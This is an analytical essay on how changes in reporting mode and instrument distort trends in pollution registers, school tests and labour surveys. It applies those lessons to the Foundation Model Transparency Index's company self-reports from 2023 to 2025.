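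In a hypothetical survey of graduates, records show that 20% of those invited once failed a course. Among those who respond by phone, records show that 16% did, but only 10% admit it. The survey's figure is therefore 10 percentage points too low. Four of those points are missing because graduates who had failed a course were less willing to take part, and 6 because some who took part hid the failure. Without records, researchers would see only the 10%. Pew Research Center lacked such records for most of its questions and could not tell whether phone or web answers were closer to the truth, although it cites earlier studies with known true values in which self-administered surveys were generally more accurate.

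### Paper changes in the Toxics Release Inventory

After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the public each year how much of each listed chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects the reports, factory by factory, in the Toxics Release Inventory. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes the inventory's first decade or so. For the chemicals and industries covered throughout, reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, and many people credited public disclosure.

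The companies' first reports showed far larger releases than outsiders had expected. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry denounced the figure as paranoid. When companies had to add up their own releases, the total came to 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times as much. The two figures may not cover the same chemicals, and the EPA later took some off the list, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Companies knew things that no outside estimate had captured, and they disclosed them, despite the embarrassment, because the law required it.

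The later fall is harder to interpret. The law let companies estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and choose among several ways of estimating. In 1994 the paper industry's trade association adopted new methods, and some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold. A change of method could also make emissions seem to drop suddenly. Graham and Miller mention that this may have happened at some companies that began with cautious estimates, which tend to be high, and then switched to measurements.

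A factory could also report less waste than the year before by reclassifying an activity from on-site recycling to "in-process recovery," which it did not have to report. The EPA's instructions did not define in-process recovery, so each factory could decide what counted. Graham and Miller call such shifts "paper changes" and report that they accounted for half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994.

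That figure comes from Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, who surveyed factories by telephone about the reasons for their reductions. Miller co-wrote both papers. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, instead summarise the same survey as showing that changes in operations and production explained over 90% of the reductions. The two summaries probably describe different quantities. Graham and Miller refer to waste, most of which factories recycle or treat, while Currie and Schmieder refer to releases, which were only about a tenth of the waste. Reclassifying a recycling process can remove a lot of waste from the reports without changing how much a factory releases. In either case, the evidence has a weakness, because the researchers relied on the factories' own answers to check the factories' reports.

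The EPA's own rules also changed the reported figures without a matching change in pollution. Reported pollution fell slightly in 2004, which the agency publicised. OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* noted that the agency's analysis attributed the fall mainly to new reporting standards for mining. Without them, the total would have risen slightly. OMB Watch was a campaigning group, but here it was relying on the EPA's explanation.

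Reporting thresholds cause a further problem. Under the federal rules, a factory doesn't have to report most listed chemicals if it uses less than 10,000 pounds of each in a year (the limit is 25,000 pounds if it makes or processes them). A factory might use 10,400 pounds of a solvent one year and release 3,000, then use 9,900 pounds the next year and release 2,900. Its reported releases would drop from 3,000 pounds to nothing, although its real releases fell by only 100. In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) studied a Massachusetts programme with similar thresholds and estimated that such non-reporting could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases. Bennear also sorted the factories into four equal groups from cleanest to dirtiest, and found that up to 45% of them landed in the wrong group if behaviour around the thresholds was ignored.

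Factories that break the law by not reporting may distort the total less. Currie and Schmieder cite an enforcement campaign in Minnesota that found many of them, but most were small polluters, so adding them barely changed the overall figures. Leaving them out would matter more for a list of the cleanest factories, because a missing report looks the same as a clean record.

Even where pollution really fell, disclosure may not have been the cause. Lower methanol discharges from three paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in toxic discharges to surface water after 1988. One mill had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. According to Graham and Miller, executives elsewhere did react to the published lists, mainly to get off the list of top polluters before the next edition. They favoured quick measures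 such as better cleaning routines and simple chemical substitutions, and some of the substitutes may have been toxic chemicals that the list did not cover.

In a separate presentation, Bennear (2008) tested for reactivity, meaning whether reporting itself led factories to improve, by comparing chemicals within the same factory. If it did, releases of newly listed chemicals should have followed a different trend from those of chemicals already on the list. The difference was usually not statistically significant, though a couple of industries showed a small improvement. This result weakens the case for reactivity but doesn't rule it out, because the comparison would miss a factory that responded to publicity by reducing releases of all its chemicals at once.

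### Reported and measured pollution

Air monitors provide an independent check on the emissions that factories report. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with concentrations recorded by EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. A mismatch at one monitor is weak evidence of misreporting, since wind, traffic and neighbouring factories also affect the reading. It is harder for these factors to explain a general pattern of reported drops larger than measured ones.

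Marchi and Hamilton also examined the digits of the reported numbers. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit *d*:

*share(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)*

About 30% of the figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. If the monitors' readings for a chemical become steadily less common as the first digit rises, the factories' reported figures should too. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not. Marchi and Hamilton conclude that factories were not reporting accurate estimates of these emissions. The test can't distinguish dishonesty from careless rounding, or show whether the reported amounts are too high or too low.

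Self-reports can also become more accurate over time, which creates a false trend. In 2001 the EPA tightened its rules on lead and lowered the reporting threshold to 100 pounds. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used Benford's law to examine reports from before and after the change and found a significant improvement in accuracy. Suppose a factory emits 100 pounds of lead and reports 60% of it. A few years later it emits 90 pounds and reports 95%. Its reported emissions have risen from 60 pounds to about 86, although its real emissions have fallen.

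Benzene monitoring at US refineries shows how incomplete both kinds of evidence can be. US rules require refineries to measure benzene, which causes cancer, at the edge of their sites. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found that measured levels had fallen nationally since the requirement began. But refineries report these measurements themselves, and the EPA Office of Inspector General (2023) found that some had not submitted all the required data, which might have left out high readings. Some also used models to estimate how much benzene came from sources the rule did not cover. If those estimates were too high, a refinery could appear to be within the limit when it was not.

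Modelling suggested that some refineries had emitted far more than they reported. Oil & Gas Watch's *Refineries Under-Reported Benzene Emissions by as Much as 28-Fold*, published on a news site run by campaigners, describes one event at a refinery near Houston when emissions reached over 200 times the reported annual average rate. At that rate, a refinery would emit its entire reported total for the year in less than two days, although a brief peak above an average isn't in itself evidence of a false report. The emissions are modelled, so the multiple depends partly on the model.

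Companies also make mistakes that overstate their pollution. AMSA, an association of American sewage agencies, compared factories' reports with its members' monitoring of industrial waste water. It found factories reporting releases of acids that they had used to neutralise their waste. These factories had misunderstood the form. Under the EPA's rules, they should have reported a release of zero for any acid neutralised to a pH of 6 or above.

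Despite these faults, the reports do track something real. Currie and Schmieder found that when a county's reported releases were higher, pregnancies there were shorter and birth weights lower. The link was stronger for chemicals known to harm development than for others, and stronger for leaks near the ground than for emissions from tall stacks, which travel further. Invented numbers would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, similarly found that refineries' reported toxic releases moved with their other air pollution and their spending on pollution control. Neither result establishes that releases really fell by the reported 46%, because a measure can be accurate enough to be useful in research and still exaggerate a trend.

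### From factories to AI companies

Pew's respondents reported on themselves in both modes, and only the presence of an interviewer changed. In AI assessment, the most important change is from outsiders searching for information to companies reporting it, as when the transparency index began asking developers for their answers in 2024. So the finding that people are franker on a web form doesn't carry over. A company that fills in a public questionnaire wants approval, knows that everyone will see its score, and can often read the scoring rules in advance. All three conditions encourage flattering answers, whether the company replies by form, by email or in a meeting. A confidential interview with an employee might remove one of them, but the employee would be a different respondent, with different knowledge and perhaps a grievance.

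Haste and the order of answer options should affect a company less than someone answering a telephone survey, because several people at the company can draft the answer, look things up and correct each other. Lawyers may then review the answer, which can lower the company's score as well as raise it. For example, a company may have tested a model for a dangerous ability but decline to say so because the statement could be used against it in court. Its self-report would then make it look less careful than it is.

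The Toxics Release Inventory is the closer parallel, and of its problems, undefined terms are probably the most relevant to AI safety assessments. If a questionnaire asks whether outsiders tested a model before release, a company might honestly count only independent researchers one year and include a customer with early access the next. An assessor can prevent much of this by defining "outsiders" and "tested" on the form, and by asking the company to report any change in its interpretation since the previous round.

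AI companies can usually choose whether to answer safety questionnaires, and some don't. Factories were required to report to the pollution register. Currie and Schmieder write that the EPA could fine them $27,500 per violation per day and carried out more than 3,200 inspections in the first five years. The effect of missing answers on a trend depends on the scoring. In the pollution register, a missing report lowered the total and made industry look better. An index that gives no points for a blank answer makes the company look worse, and one that drops non-responding companies from its average may make the industry look better if those companies had low scores. Pew Research Center could give more weight to under-represented groups because it had 1,500 respondents in each mode. With a dozen AI companies, there may be no similar company to stand in for one that doesn't answer.

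The other large difference is that pollution leaves physical traces, which a monitor at the edge of a company's site can detect. No monitor can detect whether managers listened to a warning from a safety team. Some claims can still be checked with outsiders, such as the organisation that tested a model, and others can be checked against documents. The EPA's *TRI Data Quality* lists among its targets factories that gave significantly different figures to different EPA programmes, and factories that entered the same quantities in several sections of the form for more than two years. An AI assessor could likewise compare a company's questionnaire with what it told investors or regulators, and look closely at answers copied unchanged from the previous year.

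The EPA also telephones the facilities with the largest changes from the year before, whether increases or decreases. An assessor who verifies only the points that a company claims can find overstatement but not understatement. To learn which way the error runs, the assessor also has to check a sample of the points that the company didn't claim. An outside search might turn up a policy that the person filling in the form didn't know about, much as the sewage agencies found factories reporting pollution that they hadn't caused.

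Assessors can still use random assignment if they apply it to questions instead of companies. Suppose they need answers to 100 yes-or-no indicators for each of 12 companies, or 1,200 answers in total. For each company, they could pick 50 indicators at random and search for the answers themselves before sending out the form, then rely on the company for the other 50. Each company would contribute equally to both modes, so differences between companies could not create a gap. If about half the answers are yes, the standard error of the difference between the modes is √(0.25/600 + 0.25/600), or about 3 percentage points. A mode effect of 7 points, like the one in the invented institute, would then be statistically significant by the usual standard about two times in three. Clusters of related indicators would make the estimate less precise, and averaging over all companies could hide a large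 effect at one of them.

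## What happened when long-running surveys and tests were redesigned

Assessors can learn how a new mode affects results before relying on it by splitting one round's questions between two modes. National testing bodies and statistics offices have faced the same problem with much larger tests and surveys, and several have published what went wrong. An American reading test was changed in 1986 without such a comparison. In the early 1990s, the old and new versions of the US unemployment survey were run side by side, but the first estimate of the difference was still wrong. PISA, an international school test, moved to computers in 2015 after a randomised experiment, but researchers disagreed about what the results showed.

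### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that officials did not believe the drop because scores in the other subjects looked normal and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall in reading. The officials held back their report on trends and looked for a mistake. They considered the sampling, the statistics, the questions and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day.

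Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left changes to the assessment as a possible explanation, but several had been made at once, and the team concluded that the existing data could not show how much they had mattered. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, had listed some of these changes in advance, including a new definition of the age groups and a single testing period in spring instead of three spread over the school year.

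The Education Department also appointed a panel of 15 experts, whose findings appear in Rothman (1988), *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. The panel noted that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak pupils had widened, so the panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker readers most. It also suspected that the 1984 scores were too high. Tougher graduation rules might have led some weak 17-year-olds to drop out of school, which would have raised the average of those who stayed (a composition effect). One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the fall in scores was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics.

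NAEP could not settle this by analysing the 1986 answers further, so in 1988 it gave pupils both the 1984 and the 1986 tests. Suppose pupils in the same year scored 5 points lower on the 1986 test than on the 1984 test. The change of test would then explain 5 points of a 7-point fall between the original rounds, leaving 2 points for real change and chance.

The results appeared in Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, the team found only a slight decline between 1984 and 1986, followed by a recovery in 1988. The quick recovery counts against Chall's explanation, since schools were unlikely to have reversed their teaching methods within two years. The team attributed the steep fall in the 1986 scores mainly to context, because the 1986 test had asked the 1984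 questions in different surroundings. Albert Beaton, who co-wrote the report, is remembered for its advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." But the team admitted that it did not fully understand the results, and NAEP permanently left the 1986 scores out of its reading trend.

NAEP ran a "long-term trend" test that it kept as fixed as possible, alongside a main test that it updated to follow the school curriculum. The National Center for Education Statistics' *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report* (2005) says that pupils received identical reading booklets in seven rounds between 1984 and 1999. For 9- and 13-year-olds, the mathematics and science booklets included a section of reading questions that did not count towards the reading trend. NAEP kept that section only so that the other questions would appear alongside the same material as in 1986.

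### The US unemployment rate in 1994

The Current Population Survey interviews about 60,000 households a month and provides the US unemployment rate. By the 1980s some of its wording, last revised in 1967, had become outdated. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, give the example of "layoff", which had once meant a temporary loss of work after which people expected their employer to call them back, but which most people by the late 1980s used for losing a job permanently. The survey's manual also told interviewers to ask anyone who seemed to be a homemaker whether she had spent the week "keeping house or something else".

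In January 1994 the survey switched to a new questionnaire, and interviewers began using computers for all interviews. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had been testing the new method since July 1992 on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month to see how it would affect the results. Unemployment in this parallel survey was about half a percentage point higher than in the main one, so the Bureau expected the redesign to raise the official rate by that much.

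The two surveys then swapped methods from January to May 1994, with the main survey using the new method and the parallel survey using the old one. The parallel survey still had the higher unemployment rate. If the new method had caused the earlier difference, the main survey's rate should now have been higher. Something about the parallel survey itself seemed to be raising its figures, whichever method it used.

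The swap made it possible to estimate the two effects separately. If *m* is the effect of the new method and *p* is the effect of being in the parallel survey, then

*before January 1994: parallel − main = m + p*

*from January 1994: main − parallel = m − p*

Adding the two lines and halving gives *m*, and subtracting the second from the first and halving gives *p*. Polivka and Miller used a version that also allowed for sampling error, and estimated *m* at 0.079 points and *p* at 0.41. These estimates imply a gap of about 0.49 before the swap and −0.33 after it. The estimate of *m* has a standard error of 0.076, so it isn't clearly different from zero. If the Bureau had lowered its 1994 rates by 0.5 points to match the old series, it would have announced a fall in unemployment of about 0.4 points that never happened.

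This calculation assumes that both effects stayed the same after the swap, which the two surveys alone cannot prove. But without a parallel-survey effect, the same new method would have had to raise measured unemployment by half a point in 1993 and lower it by a third of a point in 1994. A separate estimate, based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims, also put the effect of the change at about 0.08 points. The parallel survey may have differed because its interviewers, according to some supervisors, had fewer households each and so had more time to pursue those that didn't respond at first. An AI institute that repeats its old outside search for comparison could have the same problem if researchers who know they are part of an experiment search harder than the original team did.

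The overall unemployment rate hardly moved, but some figures for particular groups changed a lot. The new method raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 or over by 69%. It also raised the share of unemployed people who were returning to the job market after time away from 25% to about 33%, and reduced the shares in most other categories.

### PISA's move to computers

PISA, run by the OECD, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every three years. Until 2012 its main scores came from paper tests. In 2015, according to Schools Week, 57 of the 72 participating countries used computers. That year the OECD also changed its statistical model for scoring answers.

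OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* describes the trial held to prepare for the switch from paper to computer. The target was 1,950 students in each country that planned to switch. Within each school, students were randomly assigned to groups. About 23% answered old questions on paper, 35% answered the same questions on a computer, and the rest answered new questions on a computer.

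Questions that were hard on paper were generally hard on a computer too, with a correlation of 0.94. The OECD took this to mean that both versions measured the same construct. But the correlation would have been just as high if the computer had made every question harder by the same amount, so the OECD also compared three models of how switching to a computer affected students' answers. In the first, the switch changed the difficulty of every question equally, while in the second, the change varied by question. The third added a separate computer skill that varied between students. The second model fit the answers much better than the first, and the third improved the fit very little.

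The OECD therefore let the difficulty of the affected questions differ between modes and used the apparently unaffected ones to link the 2015 scores to the earlier ones. But a question with no detectable mode effect may still be slightly harder on a computer, and if most of the linking questions are, the trend will be too low.

John Jerrim, an education researcher at University College London, complained in FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison* (2018) that little clear evidence from the trial had been published. He and his colleagues analysed the data for Germany, Ireland and Sweden. They found that students on computers scored lower than students on paper, by an average of 22 points in Germany, 15 in Ireland and 11 in Sweden, according to *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results* by Save Our Schools, an Australian campaign group. The group equates the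 German gap with more than six months of schooling.

These gaps were measured before correction, so they do not by themselves show that the published trends were wrong. The dispute was about whether one international correction worked for each country. The three gaps average 16 points. If the OECD had simply added 16 points to every computer score, German scores would still have been 6 points too low and Swedish scores 5 points too high. The actual correction was made question by question, but it was also the same for every country.

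The OECD tested whether any mode effect remained in individual countries after its correction. Among 57 national samples, it found a significant difference in two for mathematics, one for reading and three for science. However, the test could detect only large differences. PISA scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so with roughly 450 students on paper and 680 on computers, the standard error of the difference is about 100 × √(1/450 + 1/680), or 6 points. Because it was testing so many samples, the OECD required a difference of more than three standard errors, or about 18 points. By this rough calculation, a country's students could have done 15 points worse on computers than the correction allowed for without the test detecting it.

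The OECD's study warns that the trial could have missed small and moderate effects and could not support conclusions about single countries. In Tes' *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*, an OECD official cited the same limitation against Jerrim's findings, but it applies equally to any claim that the correction worked in each country. A larger trial could have settled the matter. For the 2019 round of TIMSS, another international school test, the organisers planned for each country switching to computers to give the old paper questions to an additional nationally representative sample.

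### Overlap waves and splices

NAEP in 1988 and the two American employment surveys in 1992–94 each used an overlap wave, a round in which the old and new instruments are both used on the same subjects or on comparable samples. An overlap wave usually has to be paid for in years when nothing seems to be wrong. Polivka and Miller write that the Bureau had tested several recommended changes in the 1980s but couldn't introduce them because it lacked the money for a large overlap sample. NAEP didn't run an overlap wave in 1986, and it lost a round of its reading trend as a result.

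Once there is an overlap, an analyst can splice the two series, which means converting the old scores to the new scale. One way is to add the difference between the two instruments in the overlap year, and another is to multiply by their ratio:

*converted score = old score + (N − O)*

*converted score = old score × N / O*

*N* is the average under the new instrument in the overlap year, and *O* is the average under the old one. Suppose an index of AI companies uses outside search through 2025 and self-report from 2025 on, so 2025 has both.

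| Year | Outside search | Self-report | Spliced by difference | Spliced by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | – | 30 | 25 |
| 2025 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2026 | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Without a splice, the average seems to triple, from 20 to 60. With a difference splice it doubles, and with a ratio splice it rises by a factor of 2.4. The right choice depends on why the modes differ. If the outside search consistently finds 80% of what companies disclose, the ratio splice is correct, because 20 points from the search correspond to 25 from disclosure. The difference splice is correct if self-report instead adds about ten internal practices that no search could find, regardless of what else the company discloses.

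Two averages from one year can't show whether a ratio or a difference fits better, but the individual companies' scores may. A ratio fits better if self-report adds about 5 points for companies that scored 20 under outside search and 15 points for those that scored 60, while a difference fits better if it adds about 10 points for both groups. A ratio can also produce impossible results near the top of a scale. In this example, that ratio would convert a score of 85 out of 100 to 106.

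The choice between adding a difference and multiplying by a ratio matters most for scores far from those in the overlap year. For the unemployment rate of men aged 65 or over, Polivka and Miller estimated a difference of 1.93 percentage points and a ratio of 1.69. For 1993, when the old rate was 3.2%, the two methods give similar adjusted rates, 5.1% and 5.4%. For a year with an old rate of 5%, they would give 6.9% and 8.5%. Polivka and Miller recommend ratios for comparisons over long periods, because the adjustment is then proportional to the rate.

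Both kinds of splice assume that the gap between the old and new instruments was the same in earlier years as during the overlap. The "layoff" question shows how this assumption can fail. It worked well when people used the word in the survey's sense, but became less accurate as the meaning shifted. A correction estimated in 1994 might therefore be right for 1990 but wrong for 1970.

Sometimes it is better not to splice the old and new figures. The old employment survey counted people as "discouraged workers" if they wanted a job but had given up looking because they thought there were none. The new one also required them to be available for work and, in most cases, to have looked for a job within the past year. Under the new definition, the measured number halved. Multiplying the old figures by 0.5 would make the series look continuous, but we still wouldn't know how many people in 1985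 met the new definition. The honest presentation is a marked break in the series, where the publisher shows both sets of figures, states what changed, and doesn't connect them with a line. The Bureau also did not adjust its official pre-1994 unemployment figures for the redesign, but it offered the conversion factors to researchers who wanted them.

### Link error

An estimated splice is never exact, and its uncertainty belongs in the margin of error of any trend that crosses it. This extra uncertainty is the link error. The standard error of a change between two rounds becomes

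*SE(change) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + LE²)*

*SE₁* and *SE₂* are the standard errors of the two averages, and *LE* is the link error. Suppose a country's average score on a test like PISA rises by 8 points, each average has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the link error is 4 points.

Without the link error, the standard error of the change is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 points. The rise is 2.3 times as large, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96, so it would count as statistically significant. With the link error, the standard error is √(2.5² + 2.5² + 4²) = 5.3 points. The rise is only 1.5 times as large and could easily be due to chance.

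Testing more students reduces the first two terms but not the link error. An index that covers all the leading AI developers has almost no sampling error, so its margin of error can look like zero even when the link error is large. Each revision also adds uncertainty. If an index revises its instrument four times and each link has an independent error of 4 points, the comparison of the first round with the last has a link error of √(4 × 4²) = 8 points.

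Linking errors affect comparisons between countries' trends less than they affect the trends themselves. If the same link joins the old and new scores for every country, an error in it shifts all their trends by the same amount. One country's rise of 8 points and another's fall of 2 may both be off by 4 in the same direction, but the 10-point difference between them is unaffected. The same holds for two companies in an index, provided the change of instrument affected both equally.

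The link error for an industry average understates the uncertainty about a single company if the change's effect on that company was not measured. In an overlap wave with 12 companies, self-report might add 10 points to scores on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between companies. As a rough guide, the link error would then be 6/√12, or 1.7 points, for the industry average and about 6 points for a single unmeasured company.

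The formula also doesn't protect against a correction that is wrong in a consistent direction. If the computer test lowered German students' scores by 6 points more than the OECD's correction allowed for, Germany's trend would be 6 points too low, no matter how carefully anyone calculated the link error.

### Freezing an instrument or updating it

NAEP's experience makes a strong case for freezing an instrument. NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008) states that even changes in the order or timing of questions can produce unacceptably large errors when the aim is to measure small changes over time. NAEP therefore keeps questions together in fixed blocks, and it assumes that an estimate of a question's difficulty is valid only in the booklet it came from. When it has to link two versions, it prefers to give them to equivalent random samples of students rather than rely on a few shared questions.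 (The anchor items that join versions of an AI test carry the same risk.)

Interviewers for the employment survey used to ask people to describe their work afresh each month, and small differences in wording made it look as if 39% had changed occupation since the month before. After the redesign, interviewers read back the previous answer and asked whether anything had changed. The figure dropped to 7%, close to the true rate of about 6 or 7%. With the old question, the series would have stayed consistent, but its figures would have been more than five times the true rate. AI assessors could also show companies their previous answers to avoid recording false changes, although this would make it easier to leave an outdated answer in place.

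A question's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. In NAEP's unchanged test, some reading questions worked differently in 1999 than in 1996, and the analysts had to estimate their difficulty separately for each year. A questionnaire for AI companies would probably become outdated faster than a reading test. Companies can also learn to satisfy the old questions, so an unchanged questionnaire may increasingly measure how well they have prepared for it.

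NAEP runs both a frozen test, called the long-term trend test, to measure change over decades and an updated test to measure what schools currently teach. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Long-Term Trend Results to Be Released on June 10, 2026*, the results of the two cannot be compared. Running two tests also costs more than running one, and the frozen test is vulnerable to cuts because it covers the same subjects with older questions. Education Week (2025) reports that the Trump administration cancelled the long-term trend test for 17-year-olds in February 2025, after more than 50 years.

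An AI index could get much of the benefit at a lower cost by keeping perhaps 20 of its 100 indicators fixed, along with their scoring rules and the method for finding evidence. It would report the trend from those 20 and use all 100 for the current ranking. After the 1986 anomaly, Zwick and colleagues recommended that new questions count towards long-range trends only after two consecutive rounds of use. The same rule would let an index replace its fixed indicators gradually. However, the trend would describe only the 20 fixed indicators, and companies might give them special attention.

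The Human Development Index combines countries' life expectancy, education and income. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as an index that was revised and kept its standing. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced literacy and school enrolment with years of schooling and changed the formula for combining the three parts. It recalculates earlier years with the current method, so readers can follow a country's progress within a single edition. This works because statistics on schooling and income in 1990 still exist and anyone can put them into a new formula. The makers of an AI index can do the same only if they have kept the evidence behind the old scores and that evidence covers what the new version measures.

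## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

Over three editions, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has changed how it gathers evidence, most of its questions and about half of its list of companies. It never ran an overlap wave. But it published every company's scores and, from 2024, the reports behind them, and it marked which of the 2024 points rested on information that companies had not previously made public. Readers can use this material to break down much of the rise in scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025 into its causes.

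### Three editions

For the first edition, in October 2023, the team followed a written protocol to search the internet for public information on ten companies. Stanford CRFM sent each company its scores before publication. All ten replied and eight contested some scores, so even this round's scoring was not purely external. The average score was 37 out of 100, with Amazon lowest at 12 and Meta highest at 54.

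In May 2024 the team kept the 100 indicators and the standard for earning each point, but asked companies for reports instead of searching public documents itself. It asked 19 companies, and 14 sent reports. Bommasani and colleagues explain that searching takes a lot of work and can miss information, and that public documents often answer a question only indirectly. Two smaller changes were that companies now chose which of their models to report on, and that they discussed their scores with the team over several weeks of emails and video calls. In 2023 they had two weeks to object to their scores. The average score rose to 58.

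For the third edition, in December 2025, the team rewrote the indicators and contacted 23 companies. Only seven agreed to send reports (30%, down from 74% the year before). One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The team used public sources to write reports on six more companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists both groups. The average score fell to 40.69. The 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's page in July 2026.

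Nine companies appeared in both 2024 and 2025, and six of them had also been there in 2023.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
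| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |

The December 2025 paper contradicts itself on two of these companies. One passage gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but the 13 scores match the published average only if Anthropic has 46 and Meta has 31. The paper also puts Meta's fall since 2024 at 29 points in one place and 23 in another. The correct figure is 29, and 23 is the fall since 2023.

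### The rise from 37 to 58

Changes in which companies took part explain only about 2 points of the 21-point rise in the average score from 2023 to 2024. Cohere and Inflection took part in 2023 but not in 2024. They had averaged roughly 28, so leaving them out raises the 2023 average from 37 to about 39. The six companies that joined in 2024 averaged 57.5, within a point of the eight returning companies, so they barely changed the average. The other 19 points come from the returning companies, which all improved.

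For three of those eight, the team scored the same model both times, using the same indicators and standards, about half a year apart. OpenAI gained 1 point for GPT-4, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 for Jurassic-2. These gains also happen to average 19 points, but no single correction would work for all three companies. Subtracting 19 points from every company-reported score would leave OpenAI 18 points below its 2023 score and AI21 Labs 31 points above its 2023 score.

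OpenAI's score rose only slightly, even though it had missed 52 points in 2023. OpenAI added only a clarification that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting machine-generated content because the tool was inaccurate. The scores don't show whether the 2023 search had already found nearly everything OpenAI had disclosed or whether OpenAI put little effort into finding more.

Much of the general rise came from new information. The 14 companies each disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added an average of 14.2 points to their scores. Some disclosures earned no points; several companies, for example, said they paid data workers more than the local minimum wage but did not meet the standard for a point. Without the 14.2 points, the average would have been about 44. This is the closest available figure to a repeat of the 2023 measurement, because it counts only what the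 companies had already made public. It is 7 points above the 2023 average, and the departure of Cohere and Inflection accounts for about 2 of those points. The other 5 would have to come from documents the 2023 search missed, differences between old and new models, and anything the companies published voluntarily in between. This is a rough estimate, because the returning companies may have disclosed more or less new information than the newcomers.

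AI21 Labs shows the same mixture on a larger scale. About half of its 75 points, or roughly 37, came from new information, so about 13 points of its gain must have come from another source, even though the model had not changed. The 2023 scorers may have missed some documents or given them too little credit, or the company may have published some between the two rounds.

The team published the companies' reports, so anything a company reported to the team also became public. For example, Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Most of the rise was therefore real disclosure, whereas a mode effect in an opinion poll changes only the answers. But the team's own request prompted this disclosure, so it counts as reactivity under the definitions used here, and it is weak evidence of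 what the companies would have published if nobody had asked.

Some of the new information was also thin. The largest share concerned the workers who label and write training data, and several companies simply stated that they used no outside workers. The average score on these indicators rose from 17% to 50%, but it was only 36% among companies that had not made that statement. The scoring rules also require an explicit statement even where the answer is obvious. A company that trains its models in its own data centres gets no point for disclosing who owns the hardware unless it states in writing that it does. Companies are prompted to state this when they fill in a form, but a search can find the statement only if the company has already written it.

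Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) had already raised a related objection to the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which the research group EleutherAI also published. They argue that the index measures how well companies document a commercial product. If they are right, asking companies to fill in a 100-item form was bound to raise the score, because a completed form is documentation.

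The gains by subject partly support the idea that companies supplied information that outsiders could not see. Averaged over all companies in each edition, scores improved most in computing (2.4 more indicators per company) and data labour (2.3 more), both largely internal matters. But the average score on policies for how models should behave also rose, from 23% to 69%, and companies often publish such policies anyway. For those indicators, a company mostly had to point to a policy or explain how it worked.

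Even with company reports, the companies' combined score for outside access to training data fell from 4 of a possible 20 points in 2023 to 2 of 28 in 2024. Companies could also lose points under the new method that they would have earned under the old one. In 2023 the searchers sometimes gave a company credit for a document that the company itself did not think sufficient. In 2024 the team deferred to the companies and gave zero for any indicator that a company did not claim.

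It is harder to say whether the companies were reacting to their poor scores in 2023 or to the request for a report in 2024. In the face recognition audits that Bommasani and colleagues cite as a model, companies that had been audited before did far better than newcomers. In the transparency index, newcomers did almost as well as returning companies, which suggests that the companies were reacting to the request. However, all six newcomers had volunteered, so they may have been unusually open to begin with. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which were near the bottom in 2023, also made two of the three largest gains, which is some evidence that companies were reacting to their scores.

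### The fall from 58 to 41

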